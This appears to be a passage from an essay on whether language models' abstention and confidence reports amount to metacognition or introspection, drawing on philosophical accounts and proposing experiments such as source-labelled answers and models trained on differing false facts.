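If a language model abstains whenever its answer probabilities are nearly flat, its abstention is first-order in Fleming and Daw's sense, because the same probabilities determine both the answer and the decision to abstain. By Carruthers's standard, the abstention isn't metacognitive, because the model doesn't need to represent itself as unsure. In Perner's terms, the model may be in a state of uncertainty, but nothing shows that it knows this.

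Proust's account fits this model a little better. Flat probabilities mean that several answers are competing, and Proust thinks this is one of the signs that can produce a feeling of doubt. But there is no evidence that the model has such a feeling. Smith's comparison with people is also weaker for a language model, because a model trained on human writing could behave like a person for reasons that don't apply to a monkey.

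A model's separate self-assessment may also help to predict when it abstains, as verbal confidence did in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. The self-assessment could come from a second-order computation, or it might only measure a general reluctance to answer. It would support a second-order model only if it also improved predictions of whether the answer is right.

For Carruthers, it would still matter whether the model is assessing its own belief or only the fact in question. If it gives 80% confidence to its answer about who won an award, it may be judging only how likely it is that the person won. But a model has learned from text how people talk about beliefs, so it might be able to apply the idea of belief to itself, which a monkey probably can't. Saying "I'm 80% sure" isn't enough to show this, because the model could have learned the phrase without using it to describe itself.

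Researchers could show a model the same answer twice, labelled once as its own and once as coming from another model with a known accuracy. If the model's confidence in the answer depends only on the answer itself, the label shouldn't change it. If it also depends on the source, it should be higher for a source that is right 84% of the time than for one that is right 60% of the time. Models might rate their own answers higher regardless of accuracy, so the researchers should check whether this preference is weaker on subjects where the model is less accurate.

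Some philosophers want a definition of introspection that could apply to AI as well as animals. Englund and Beran discuss one by Kammerer and Frankish, in which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way it can use to control its behaviour. Englund and Beran think primates' metacognitive responses are directed at current mental states and help control behaviour. They take no position on whether primates represent those states, but note that the definition doesn't require an animal to represent a mental state *as* a mental state.

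The steering experiments suggest that language models can also use internal signals to control behaviour. Singh and colleagues dispute whether the models represent their own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* sets a lower standard for introspection, and a model that used a stored confidence signal to rate its answer might meet that standard without having any thought about what it believes.

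Ackerman's Second Chance Game comes closer to testing self-attributed belief, because a model has to work out what it would have answered, whether or not that answer was right. A stricter version could again use invented people. Researchers could teach two copies of a model different false birthplaces for the same person, then give both the correct one in a prompt. Each copy should give the correct birthplace when asked where the person was born, and the false one it was taught when asked what it would have said before the correction.

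A copy could still pass by giving whichever false answer it produces most readily, so the researchers should also ask it what the other copy would have said. If it can tell its own former belief from false answers in general, it should say that it doesn't know.
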